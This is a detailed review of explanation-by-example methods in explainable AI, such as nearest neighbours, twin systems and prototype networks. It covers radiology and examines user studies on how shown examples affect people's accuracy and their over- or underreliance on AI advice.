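# Testing explanations by example with expert users: radiology and other fields where the right explanation is not obvious

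## What is an explanation by example, and what could make one correct?

An explanation by example justifies an AI system's output by showing one or more similar past cases with their labels. It is one technique within explainable AI, which aims to make the predictions of AI models understandable to people. Radiology more often uses saliency maps, which colour the regions of an image that most influenced a prediction. Examples appeal to physicians, though, because physicians already reason from earlier patients to the current one.

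When a radiologist opens a patient's chest X-ray, an AI system might offer the diagnosis "pneumonia" and show three earlier X-rays from the hospital's archive, each labelled pneumonia. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) describes the same arrangement for cancer on MRI scans. The X-ray being diagnosed is the query case, and the labelled collection that supplied the other three is the case base. The pneumonia label alone cannot make those three the right ones to show, because a large archive holds thousands of X-rays with that label.

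### From an X-ray to a nearest neighbour

To compare images, a neural network first turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers serve as coordinates, so each image is a point in space and the difference between two images can be measured as the distance between their points. The query case's nearest neighbour is the past case whose point is closest to its own. Embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how the calculation works.

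Suppose the query case is at (2, 2) and the case base holds only three X-rays. The usual straight-line distance, also called Euclidean or L2 distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between coordinates. For case C at (3, 4), the differences are 1 and 2, their squares add up to 5, and the distance is √5, or about 2.24.

| Case | Label | Position | Straight-line distance | Distance with first axis weighted by 0.1 | Cosine similarity |
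|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pneumonia | (2, 3) | **1.00** | 1.00 | 0.981 |
| B | normal | (4, 2) | 2.00 | **0.63** | 0.949 |
| C | pneumonia | (3, 4) | 2.24 | 2.02 | **0.990** |

By straight-line distance, the nearest neighbour is A, a pneumonia. Multiplying the squared differences on the first axis by 0.1 before adding makes B, a normal X-ray, the nearest instead, because B differs from the query only on that axis and its distance shrinks from 2.00 to 0.63. If the first axis tracked how clear the lungs look and the second tracked how the technician took the picture, the reweighted measure would mostly compare technique, and would put a healthy patient X-rayed in the same way at the top of the list.

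The last column uses cosine similarity, which compares only the points' directions from the origin and ignores their distances from it. A value of 1 means the same direction. C is nearest by this measure, so each of the three cases is the nearest neighbour under at least one measure, even though the images are the same throughout. The nearest neighbour can also change without hand-set weights. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, compare the points (5, 1) and (4, 4) as neighbours of (1, 1). The point (5, 1) is nearer by straight-line distance, at 4 against 4.24, but (4, 4) is nearer, at 3.78 against 4, when the formula uses cubes and a cube root instead of squares and a square root.

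Working systems measure closeness in different ways. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) ranks mammograms by straight-line distance, while *CheXtriev* (Akash, Tadanki and Sivaswamy, 2026) ranks chest X-rays by cosine similarity. Even the closest case may be far from the query if the case base is sparse, as Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*.

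A related idea is the nearest unlike neighbour, which *DisCERN* (2021) defines as the case x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) to the query x, among cases in the case base whose class differs from that of x. In the table, if the AI calls the query pneumonia, the nearest unlike neighbour is B. Showing B next to A would let the radiologist see what separates a pneumonia from a normal X-ray that resembles it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) instead requires the model's prediction to differ. If the model had mistaken B for a pneumonia, B would count as unlike by its label but not by its prediction.

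### Where the examples come from

Developers can add a search for neighbours to an existing neural network. The network makes its prediction as usual, and a separate program then searches the case base for cases close to the query. The simplest version measures straight-line distance between embeddings from the network's last hidden layer. Distances between raw pixels would also yield neighbours, but Poché and colleagues note that these distances carry information about the data and little about the model's inner workings.

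A more elaborate version is the twin system, which pairs the network with a nearest-neighbour model that uses the same data. In *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019), the network supplies the accurate prediction and its twin supplies the explanation. A set of weights taken from the network connects the two. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, describe how these weights work for images. Each feature that the network computes has an activation, which is its value for the image at hand. Many neighbour searches compare activations directly, but the twin system first multiplies each activation by the strength of the feature's connection to the predicted class, and compares the resulting contributions. A feature with activation 0.9 and connection 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a feature with activation 0.2 and connection 2 contributes 0.4,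 so the second feature counts for more in the search despite its lower activation.

Keane and colleagues illustrate the result with a handwritten 6 that a network misclassifies as a 1. The twin retrieves a training image of a 1. This example is wrong as a match for the true digit, but it helps a person understand the mistake.

Other models are built to classify by comparing a new case with prototypes, which are cases, or parts of cases, chosen to stand for a whole class. The best-known is ProtoPNet, which *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced and used to recognise bird species. During training, the network learns ten prototypes per species, then replaces each with the closest patch from a real training image of that species, so that every prototype has a picture. Given a new photograph, it compares each prototype with every patch and turns the closest match into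 a similarity score. For one clay-colored sparrow, the prototype of that species' head scored 3.954 and the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. The network chooses the species using a weighted sum of all the scores.

*An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* (Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays. The system labels a lesion as cancer because a patch of it resembles a prototype from training. The dataset had only 200 labelled scans from 101 patients, and the classifier's accuracy was 0.70.

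Chen and colleagues stress that their network actually uses these comparisons to classify, which no after-the-fact method can guarantee. This is a real advantage, but a person who sees two matching patches still does not know which shared feature made them match. Poché and colleagues give the example of two things that are both red and round. The person may think the model relied on colour when it relied on shape.

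A system can also show examples without proposing a diagnosis. In content-based image retrieval, a person searches an archive with an image, or a region of it, instead of words. *Content-based 3D Image Retrieval and a ColBERT-inspired Re-ranking for Tumor Flagging* (2025) describes the typical method, which is to compare embeddings, and how radiologists could use it to look up reference cases with their reports, diagnoses and outcomes. Akash and colleagues' retrieval system divides a chest X-ray into eighteen anatomical regions, such as the lung zones, the outline of the heart and the windpipe, and combines features of each region with its location before it searches. Retrieval explains an output only when somebody uses the results to justify it, but it is relevant here because radiologists have the same task either way, which is to judge a new image against old ones.

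In some experiments, researchers pick the examples by hand. A team of radiologists chooses an old X-ray that a good system might have shown, and the researchers present it to participants as the output of a working AI. This lets them control how typical or subtle the example looks and how often the advice is wrong. Because no model chose the examples, such an experiment can measure how physicians respond to them, but not whether any real system would find examples as good.

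### Four senses of "correct"

The simplest test of a shown case is whether its diagnosis matches the query's true diagnosis. This requires a reference standard, which is the diagnosis a study treats as true, for example from tissue analysis, follow-up or an expert panel. Developers of retrieval systems mostly use some form of this test because a computer can run it on thousands of images. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* counts a search as successful when the labels agree. Akash and colleagues count a retrieved X-ray as correct if it shares the finding in question, and even this test can be hard to pass. Among the top five images retrieved, 87.6% shared the finding for queries with lung opacity, a broad term for any abnormally white area, but only 27.1% did for queries with pneumonia. Pneumonia is among the less frequent findings in their collection,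 so there are fewer matches to retrieve, but a radiologist shown three images from such a search would still be unlikely to see three cases of pneumonia.

Sharing a diagnosis is also a weak test because two pneumonias can look nothing alike. A shown case might instead be correct if it resembles the query in the respects that matter medically. *RadIR* (2025) gives an example in which the query was a CT scan of a man with gynecomastia, an enlargement of the breast tissue in men. One system returned another patient with the same condition, but a rival system returned a woman, whose scan presumably looked similar for reasons irrelevant to the diagnosis. How often a system succeeds depends heavily on which respects the researcher counts. In *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography* (2025), precision among the top three scans was 0.916 when a match meant a lesion at the same anatomical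 site, but 0.595 when it meant a lesion with similar characteristics. Asking radiologists does not settle the criterion, because they disagree with each other about similarity. Studies have found this by measuring their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

Both tests so far compare one patient with another and leave the model out. If the three X-rays are meant to explain why the AI predicted "pneumonia", they should also reflect what the model used to make that prediction. This property is called faithfulness. People often mistake plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, for faithfulness. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, warns that an explanation can have either property without the other, and regards plausible but unfaithful explanations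 as more worrying because nobody can recognise them by looking. Researchers can test for the difference, for instance with placebo examples, which are cases presented as the model's neighbours but chosen by another rule, such as at random within the predicted class.

A retrieved X-ray can have the same label as the query even if the system matched them on irrelevant features. Akash and colleagues showed this by covering one anatomical region of a retrieved X-ray at a time and recalculating its similarity to the query; a large drop meant that the region had mattered. For a query with an enlarged heart, two older systems retrieved patients who also had enlarged hearts, but the matches depended on irrelevant regions. This was a single query, and they caution that these maps of which regions mattered may not be meaningful for systems that do not analyse anatomy region by region.

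Hospitals ultimately care whether the examples help clinicians make better decisions. Measuring that takes a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions, such as with and without examples. The study needs to count overreliance (following wrong AI advice) separately from underreliance (rejecting correct AI advice). An explanation that is merely persuasive will reduce underreliance and increase overreliance, so its net effect depends on how often the AI errs. This pattern appeared in a test of *Proto-Caps*, a system for judging lung nodules, where explanations made six radiologists more accurate when the model was right and more likely to make a wrong diagnosis when it was wrong.

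The success of an explanation by example also depends on what the user knows. Ford and Keane observe that someone who cannot read the Kannada script of southern India has trouble telling whether a character is a variant of the digit 3 or a different digit, and they expect non-experts to have the same difficulty with MRI scans. A survey of twin systems, *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019), lists the user's expertise among its conditions for success, along with an accurate network, weights that are faithful to the network, and neighbours whose relation to the query is not too complex.

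An explanation can be correct in some of the four senses and wrong in others, as this invented case shows. A patient with pneumonia high in the right lung is too weak to stand, so staff take the X-ray at the bedside with a portable machine. The model outputs "pneumonia", but largely because bedside X-rays in its training data often had that label. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports that real pneumonia models have taken this shortcut. The model's three nearest neighbours are bedside X-rays of patients with pneumonia low in the left lung. They share the patient's true diagnosis and reflect what the model used, but they are poor medical matches, and a radiologist who notices this might reject a correct answer.

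Suppose a colleague replaces the model's three examples with X-rays that show pneumonia in the same part of the right lung as the patient's. The diagnosis still matches, the X-rays closely resemble the patient's, and the radiologist will probably accept the right answer, but the examples no longer reflect how the model reached it. Now suppose the model's own three examples stay and the patient has heart failure instead. Both the examples' diagnosis and the disease visible in them are then wrong for this patient. They may still help if the radiologist sees how little they resemble the patient's X-ray and rejects the AI's answer.

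## What do nearest-neighbour explanations do when people already know the images?

Almost anyone can tell a handwritten 6 from a 1, so a person who sees an AI label a 6 as "1" knows at once that the AI is wrong. Many experiments on explanation by example use familiar images like these, including digits, household objects and sports photographs. Participants can judge the AI's answer without the examples, so one would expect the examples to change only what they think of the AI.

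The experiments give participants different tasks, though. Some participants rate whether the AI's answer is right, some predict what the AI will answer, and others make their own decision while seeing the AI's answer. The same example can help with one task and harm performance on another, which explains part of the disagreement between published results.

### Rating the AI's answers

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments, with 349 participants in total, on a neural network that classified images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. In both experiments, people who received examples from a twin system judged the network's misclassifications to be more correct. Kenny, Ford, Quinn and Keane pursued the question in a 2021 article in *Artificial Intelligence*. In *Cases are King* (2023), Gates, Leake and Wilkerson summarise the result of that work: the examples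 mainly changed how people understood the network's mistakes.

A neighbour of nearly the same shape may persuade people that the network had a reason for its mistake, as with the 6 that a network took for a 1. The higher rating could mean that people now understand the network better or that they have become too lenient with it, and we can't tell which from the rating alone.

The digit experiments also varied how often the network erred. Once errors rose above 4%, people trusted the network less and rated it as less correct and less reasonable. In the main experiments described below, between 30% and 75% of the AI's answers were wrong. Such high error rates are practical because a participant who sees 20 answers from an AI that errs 4% of the time will usually see at most one error. But they also give participants good reason to doubt the AI, so the results may understate how readily people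 follow a system that is nearly always right.

A neighbour shown without highlighting also leaves people guessing which shared feature produced the match. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, tried to address this by drawing boxes on the images. Their program finds the region of the query that most influenced its classification. It then looks through the regions that mattered for the classification of each of the query's 50 nearest neighbours, and picks the one with the closest embedding. The participant sees the query and one neighbour, with a box around the matching part of each.

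Kenny and colleagues tested the boxes on 163 people with photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday pictures. Each person saw 24 misclassified photographs and 8 correctly classified ones, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the program's label was correct. All the misclassified photographs came with a neighbour, and half also had boxes. With boxes, the average rating was 1.77 for one set of 12 errors and 1.93 for the other, so people still recognised most errors as errors. They take the difference between these two averages (p = 0.03) as a sign that boxes affect the ratings of certain images. But the two sets contain different photographs, which may themselves account for the difference.

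Kenny and colleagues made their more informative comparison in a second look at the data. Seven of the 24 misclassifications had received less clearly negative ratings. One was a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the network had labelled "lemon". For the four such photographs in one of the sets, the average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. This effect is small, involves few images, and reaches the usual threshold for significance only because they used a one-tailed test (p = 0.036), which counts a difference in just one direction. They regard the higher ratings as appropriate because the picture does contain lemons. That is reasonable for the pot pie, but the experiment did not independently measure how defensible each label was. It also cannot show the effect of the neighbours alone, because every participant saw them throughout.

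Gates and colleagues had people rate the explanations instead of the answers. They used records of pub visits, which most adults can judge with common sense. A system used five facts about a drinker, such as the amount consumed and the length of the stay, to predict whether that person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It justified each prediction with past cases from a collection of 85. The 89 participants in the analysis each judged 12 predictions. They scored every explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it gave good information about the system's decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system in future.

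Participants saw the past cases in one of four ways: the nearest neighbour alone, the neighbour with a table of similarities and differences, the neighbour with the same comparison in words, or the neighbour with the nearest unlike neighbour, which here was the most similar drinker on the other side of the limit. Adding the unlike neighbour lowered the ratings, although Gates and colleagues had expected it to help because it shows roughly where the boundary between the two answers lies. Convincingness was about 0.3 points lower and trust about 0.26 points lower than with the nearest neighbour alone, and the margin of error on both figures reaches almost to zero. The rating for good information was about 0.4 points lower than with the table.

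Nearest unlike neighbours may still be good explanations. About half of the system's predictions were wrong, and nobody told the participants which ones. A less convincing explanation is better when the prediction is wrong, and a drinker with a similar evening and the opposite result is a fair reason for doubt. Gates and colleagues mention earlier work by Doyle and colleagues that fits this reading. In that work, unlike neighbours had little effect overall, but people found them useful when they thought the system's recommendation was incorrect. The 2023 study collected no decisions, so it cannot show whether participants doubted the right predictions. Gates and colleagues also think that experts in a harder field might make more use of a counterexample than their participants did, most of whom had a scientific or technical background but no special knowledge of blood alcohol.

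### Predicting the AI's answers

Predicting an AI's answers is a stricter test of whether people understand it, because each prediction turns out right or wrong. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) used a classifier that sorted photographs into baseball and not baseball. Most of the photographs in the second group showed other sports. The 149 participants saw three blocks of 20 photographs. For each photograph, they said whether they thought it was about baseball, predicted the classifier's answer, and then learned what the classifier had answered. In every block, the classifier was right on 14 photographs and made three false alarms and three misses.

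In the first block, everyone saw only the photographs. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw the four nearest neighbours of each photograph.

| Correct predictions out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Neighbours from block 2 onwards | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The gap in the last block is statistically large, at roughly 0.9 standard deviations if the groups were of equal size, but it is less impressive in practical terms. A participant who recognised every photograph and assumed that the classifier was always right would score 14. People who saw no neighbours scored lower because, when they expected the classifier to make an error, they were wrong more often than right. Seeing the neighbours raised people's scores to barely above 14.

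Participants who saw neighbours seem to have treated them as votes for the class the classifier would choose. They outperformed the group without neighbours most on photographs whose neighbours mainly belonged to the class the classifier chose, and tended to do worse than that group when few neighbours did. Their predictions were better, but they were no more confident (an average of 4.75 out of 7, against 4.89 for the other group), which is one reason not to judge an explanation by how people feel about it.

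Three features of the design limit what we can conclude from these figures. The classifier used 4,096 numbers per image, but Glasgow and colleagues reduced these to two and looked for neighbours on the resulting map. Two photographs can be close on that map even if their original 4,096 numbers are not especially similar. Glasgow and colleagues also chose photographs whose neighbours often came from the other class, which might happen less often in an ordinary collection. No group saw four unrelated photographs, so the experiment does not separate the value of near neighbours from the value of seeing more pictures.

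### Deciding with the AI's help

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) came closer to the way people would use an AI at work. In the study, 161 members of the public accepted or rejected an AI's labels for ImageNet photographs. Every participant saw the photograph, the label and the AI's confidence. One group saw only these, another also saw three nearest neighbours, and the rest also saw one of three kinds of heatmap, which highlight parts of the image. Average accuracy was 76.08% with neighbours and 72.44% with the confidence score alone, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Accuracy was statistically significantly higher with neighbours than with two of the heatmaps, but Nguyen and colleagues report no such result against the confidence score alone.

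The neighbours in this experiment always came from the class the AI had named, so participants could not use them to see that a photograph was closer to images of another class. They were mainly useful for spotting a mismatch. If the AI calls a bird a lorikeet but even the three most similar lorikeets in its training data look different from it, the label is probably wrong. Before each question, all participants, including those not shown neighbours, saw a definition of the named class and three random training images of it. The gain of 3.6 percentage points therefore comes from seeing the closest examples in addition to random ones.

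The image pool was also unusual. The AI had mislabelled two-thirds of the photographs, half of those because Nguyen and colleagues had slightly altered the pixels to mislead it. Someone shown an even mix of these photographs would have scored about 67% by rejecting every label. The AI was an older network that got 73% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right. A current system would make fewer mistakes, and perhaps less obvious ones, so the size of the benefit may be different.

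Any such benefit shrinks further when people handle only part of the work. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) considers a team in which the AI decides alone when its confidence is high and people decide the rest. If the AI decides X% of the images, then

team accuracy = X% × the AI's accuracy + (100 − X)% × the people's accuracy.

The study compared four classifiers, some of which decide by comparing images, on everyday objects and on birds. Teams of people and AI did better than either alone, but the choice of classifier made little difference. If the AI decides 70% of the images and better explanations raise people's accuracy on the other 30% by 4 points, the team's accuracy rises by only 1.2 points.

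*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how people use neighbours. The study recruited 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Half judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant first decided 16 cases alone, then the same 16 with an AI that was right on 10 of them. For eight cases, the AI's answer came with weights for how much each feature had contributed. For the other eight, it came with the two nearest neighbours, each shown with its true answer and the AI's answer for it.

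| Average accuracy | Alone | AI with feature weights | AI with two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The AI alone scored 62.5% on these cases, so people shown neighbours did better than either the AI or people working alone. They cannot have done this by copying the nearest neighbour's true answer, because on the full test data it matched the correct answer only 63% of the time for income and 60% for profession. Feature weights made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, which is overreliance, but neighbours did not.

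Chen and colleagues had participants think aloud, and found that they rejected the AI's answer for several reasons. Some already had a firm view of the case; one ignored the AI because they knew that truck drivers can earn well. Others used what they knew about particular features. One noticed that a biography and both of its neighbours mentioned sophisticated art venues. The neighbours were professors, so the participant correctly rejected the AI's answer of "teacher". Many also took it as a warning when the AI had been wrong about the neighbours. Each of the 26 participants saw three cases in which the AI was wrong and neighbours were shown, making 78 decisions in total.

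| AI's answers on the two neighbours | Decisions | Participant correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| One right, one wrong | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 (87%) |

In this set of cases, whenever the AI was wrong on both neighbours, it was also wrong on the case itself. When it was wrong on the case but not on both neighbours, people mostly accepted its answer. People who rejected the AI's answer may have distrusted it or copied the neighbours' true answers. These are hard to tell apart, because with only two possible incomes they often lead to the same decision. Either way, the benefit seems to depend on showing the AI's past errors, and a system that shows only similar cases with their true labels gives users less information.

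The neighbours also had a drawback. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, people who saw neighbours switched to the correct answer less often than people who saw feature weights (67% against 71% for income, 58% against 72% for profession). This underreliance would matter more with an AI that made fewer mistakes than this one did.

Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. With 26 participants, the difference from unaided decisions was significant for profession (p = 0.04) but not for income (p = 0.07). Participants had also seen each case before, although few seemed to remember them. Thinking aloud probably made them study the neighbours more closely than usual. In the online study behind *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often spent little time on the explanation.

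### One neighbour, three tasks

The pot pie shows how much the result can depend on the task. The network might label it "lemon" and show a photograph of a lemon as its nearest neighbour. A participant rating the label may then score it higher, because the neighbour draws attention to the lemons on top. A participant predicting the network's answer will probably get it right, because the neighbour strongly suggests it. A participant naming the dish gains nothing from the neighbour, and may do worse if it makes "lemon" look acceptable.

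In the baseball experiment, the same people predicted the classifier's answers and said what the photographs showed. Seeing neighbours improved their predictions, but they got worse at identifying the photographs themselves. This group identified 98.9% of the photographs correctly before the neighbours appeared, then 92.4% in one block and 93.4% in the next, while the group without neighbours stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, only 56% of the people with neighbours were right, against 99% of those without. The published version of *Won't you see my neighbor?* adds that accuracy fell particularly when the neighbours included images from the wrong class. Some participants may have mixed up the two questions, which were asked one after the other. Even so, the result suggests that examples can affect people's own judgement even when they can already see the answer.

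Decision studies also have conflicting results. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples helped people rely on an AI appropriately less than feature weights did, while other experiments found examples better for spotting the AI's errors. These experiments differed in their data and in the kind of example they used. Neighbours drawn only from the predicted class can be evidence against the AI's answer if they look unlike the query, whereas neighbours from the whole case base can also have labels that differ from that answer.

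A radiologist given an AI's diagnosis has to decide what the patient has, so accuracy with and without the neighbours is the measure closest to that work, and ratings are the least informative. But people can see at a glance whether an AI has correctly identified a lemon or a baseball bat, while a radiologist often cannot tell so easily whether a diagnosis is right. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their experiment with dog breeds, which most people know less well than everyday objects, and found that the three neighbours made participants less accurate. Ford and Keane also moved to less familiar images, using Kannada numerals in the digit task.

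## What changes when people cannot judge the images themselves?

### Familiar and unfamiliar numerals

Ford and Keane gave 96 native English speakers living in the US, the UK or Ireland two sets of handwritten numerals to check. One set used Arabic digits, and the other used Kannada script, which the participants were unlikely to know. Before each set, participants saw a typical image of every numeral with its label. They then checked 21 of a neural network's classifications, 12 right and 9 wrong, each shown with three nearest neighbours from a twin system. For each classification, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the label was correct and how helpful they found the neighbours.

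| | Arabic, label right | Arabic, label wrong | Kannada, label right | Kannada, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness rating | 4.80 | 2.15 | 4.26 | 3.15 |
| Helpfulness rating | 4.77 | 3.49 | 4.37 | 3.71 |
| Seconds per item | 11.5 | 15.4 | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| Recognised as right or wrong | almost 100% | 77% | 90% | 43% |

The last row counts a rating of 4 or 5 as accepting the label and a rating of 1 or 2 as rejecting it. People still recognised most of the correct Kannada labels, but they caught only 43% of the wrong ones, against 77% for Arabic digits. For the correct labels, the published counts add up to fewer ratings than 96 people gave, so they seem to leave out the undecided ratings of 3. If Ford and Keane also left these out for the wrong labels, people accepted wrong Kannada labels more often than they rejected them. People spent as long on wrong Kannada labels as on wrong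 Arabic ones, so haste does not explain why they caught fewer.

People rated explanations most helpful when they accompanied correct Arabic labels, where people needed the least help. Ford and Keane suspect that people call an explanation helpful when the task felt easy. The neighbours of wrong Kannada labels scored 3.71 for helpfulness, slightly higher than those of wrong Arabic labels, although people missed most of the wrong Kannada labels. Questionnaires about trust and satisfaction showed no significant difference between the two scripts, so they would not have revealed that people were much worse at catching errors in Kannada.

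Every participant saw neighbours with every numeral, so the experiment shows an effect of familiarity but not what the neighbours added. Ford and Keane nonetheless conclude that the explanations did not improve people's accuracy on wrong Kannada labels, and that examples did help people judge the correct ones. Both claims may be true, but testing them would require a group that saw the Kannada numerals without neighbours.

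The effect of familiarity is not completely certain either, because Ford and Keane varied the script and kept the readers the same. Although they matched the two sets of images on a computed measure of similarity, the network's Kannada errors may still have been more borderline than its Arabic ones. Testing people who read Kannada would have shown whether this explained the effect.

### Lay people reading chest X-rays

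Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, asked people without medical training to diagnose chest X-rays. After a short introduction and a quiz on how to examine such an image, participants decided whether each query X-ray was normal or showed pneumonia. To help them decide, they saw two X-rays from the case base, one normal and one with pneumonia, but never the AI's own answer. The groups differed only in the rule used to choose the two examples.

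Some groups saw examples selected with a standard embedding, which a neural network learns while learning to classify X-rays as normal or pneumonia. The training rewards the network only for separating these two classes, so the embedding can place two X-rays close together even if they don't look alike to a person.

The alternative, which Liu and colleagues call human-compatible, also learns from judgements of similarity. They showed 100 crowdworkers a reference X-ray with two others and asked which of the two looked more like it. Each person answered 20 such questions, which gave 2,000 judgements. For each judgement, the training adds this penalty:

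penalty = max(d(reference, chosen) − d(reference, rejected) + 1, 0)

Here d is the straight-line distance between two embeddings. If the chosen X-ray is 2.0 from the reference and the rejected one is 2.5, the penalty is 0.5. It is zero only when the chosen X-ray is closer by at least 1. Training reduces this penalty and the usual penalty for wrong classifications together, weighted equally, so the same embedding is used to classify X-rays and to measure their similarity. Liu and colleagues object to taking the examples from a separate model trained only on similarity. They regard this as persuasion, because the examples would come from a different model than the prediction they are supposed to justify.

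They tested each embedding with two ways of picking examples. Neutral support shows the participant the nearest neighbour from each class. Persuasive support shows the nearest neighbour from the class the AI predicts and the *farthest* case from the other class. If the AI predicts pneumonia, the participant sees the most similar pneumonia X-ray next to the least similar normal one, which makes pneumonia look like the obvious answer.

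| Accuracy of lay participants | Neutral support | Persuasive support |
|---|---|---|
| Standard embedding | 63.8% | 77.0% |
| Human-compatible embedding | 79.1% | 90.0% |

Another group saw one randomly chosen X-ray from each class and scored 65.9%. The difference from the 63.8% for standard neighbours in neutral support is well within chance (p = 0.39). So for these participants, the closest normal and pneumonia X-rays, as measured by the standard embedding, were no more useful than a random X-ray from each class. The random group works much like a placebo control, but the experiment had no group without examples, so we can't tell how much of the 65.9% came from the random pair and how much from the quiz (guessing would give about 50%). In a parallel experiment with photographs of butterflies and moths, standard neighbours were harmful. People scored 60.5% with them, 77.5% with random examples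 and 95.3% with human-compatible neighbours.

People could score 90.0% in persuasive support without learning anything from the examples. The standard classifier gets 97.3% of these X-rays right on its own, so anything that pushes people towards its answer will raise their score. When the classifier mistakes a pneumonia X-ray for a normal one, the same rule selects a normal X-ray that resembles the patient's and a pneumonia X-ray that doesn't. Liu and colleagues warn that persuasive support would probably cause overreliance. They do not recommend it in practice and used it only as a further test of the embeddings.

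Even 79.1% is 18 points below what the classifier achieves alone, so people would have done far better on this task by copying its answers than by studying the examples. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of embedding matters, but it does not compare examples with ordinary AI advice.

It is also unclear why the human-compatible neighbours worked. When 50 crowdworkers compared neighbours from the predicted class side by side, they judged the human-compatible one more similar to the query in 51.6% of comparisons, no different from chance. Yet participants who used this embedding's neighbours diagnosed far better. The benefit may have come from the example in the other class, since training on labels alone barely constrains which normal X-ray ends up closest to a given pneumonia X-ray. A simulation with drawings of imaginary insects fits this idea. The simulated viewer preferred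 the human-compatible example in 81% to 92% of comparisons within the predicted class, and in 92% to 97% outside it. Liu and colleagues do not report a comparison in which real people judged X-rays from the other class.

### Accepting and rejecting bird species

When an X-ray is labelled either normal or pneumonia, there is only one possible wrong answer. Bird identification is closer to real diagnosis in this respect, because the AI has to choose among many species, some of which differ only in small details. Two experiments used the same collection of photographs of 200 bird species and asked lay people to accept or reject the AI's identification.

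*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* ran a bird experiment with 355 participants. They first saw six photographs of the species the AI had named, then the query photograph with the AI's label and confidence. By design, the AI was right on half of the query photographs. Some participants saw no neighbours, and others saw up to five photographs of the named species that resembled the query as a whole.

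The visual-correspondence explanations come from a classifier that compares details. It starts with the 50 photographs closest to the query overall and divides the query into a grid of 49 patches. It then matches each patch to its counterpart in each photograph, such as beak to beak, and scores the photograph on the five important patches that match best. It names the most common species among the 20 highest-scoring photographs. Participants saw five of the photographs of that species, with boxes around the matching patches. Another group saw neighbours from the same classifier without the boxes.

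| What participants saw | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Neighbours similar as a whole | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| Patch-matched neighbours, no boxes | 92.7% | 38.8% | 65.7% |
| Patch-matched neighbours with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

The 96.3% and both separate rates for the group without boxes are calculated here from the published overall accuracies and shares of labels accepted. A second patch-matching method, also with boxes, gave an overall accuracy of 67.6%.

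People who saw ordinary neighbours accepted almost every correct label, but also two-thirds of the wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was about the same as without neighbours. Wrong labels are easy to accept because the AI chooses a species for its resemblance to the query, so neighbours from that species will usually look like the query even when the label is wrong. For one photograph of a phoebe that two of the classifiers called an olive-sided flycatcher, all four people who saw ordinary neighbours accepted the label, while all three who saw patch-matched neighbours with boxes rejected it. The researchers note that patch matching tends to retrieve more varied photographs. They also think a box around a piece of background may make people suspicious.

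The last two rows are the most informative to compare because both groups worked with the same classifier. Adding boxes raised the share of wrong labels that people rejected by about 15 percentage points and lowered the share of right labels they accepted by about 7. The other groups judged different classifiers on different photographs, so the photographs may explain some of the gaps between them. With everyday objects, the boxes made no significant difference, and people who saw no neighbours did best (81.6%, against 75.8% with ordinary neighbours). Boxes around details may mainly help people who do not know which details to look at.

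Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, changed which species the neighbours came from. Suppose an AI misidentifies a photograph of an elegant tern as a Caspian tern. Five photographs of Caspian terns will look convincing to someone who has never heard of elegant terns. The alternative is to show one photograph from each of the five species the AI rates most probable, which may include the elegant tern. The researchers tested both displays on volunteers from their university, of whom 33 saw neighbours from the predicted species only and 27 saw neighbours from the five most probable species.

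| Neighbours shown | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| One from each of five probable species | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

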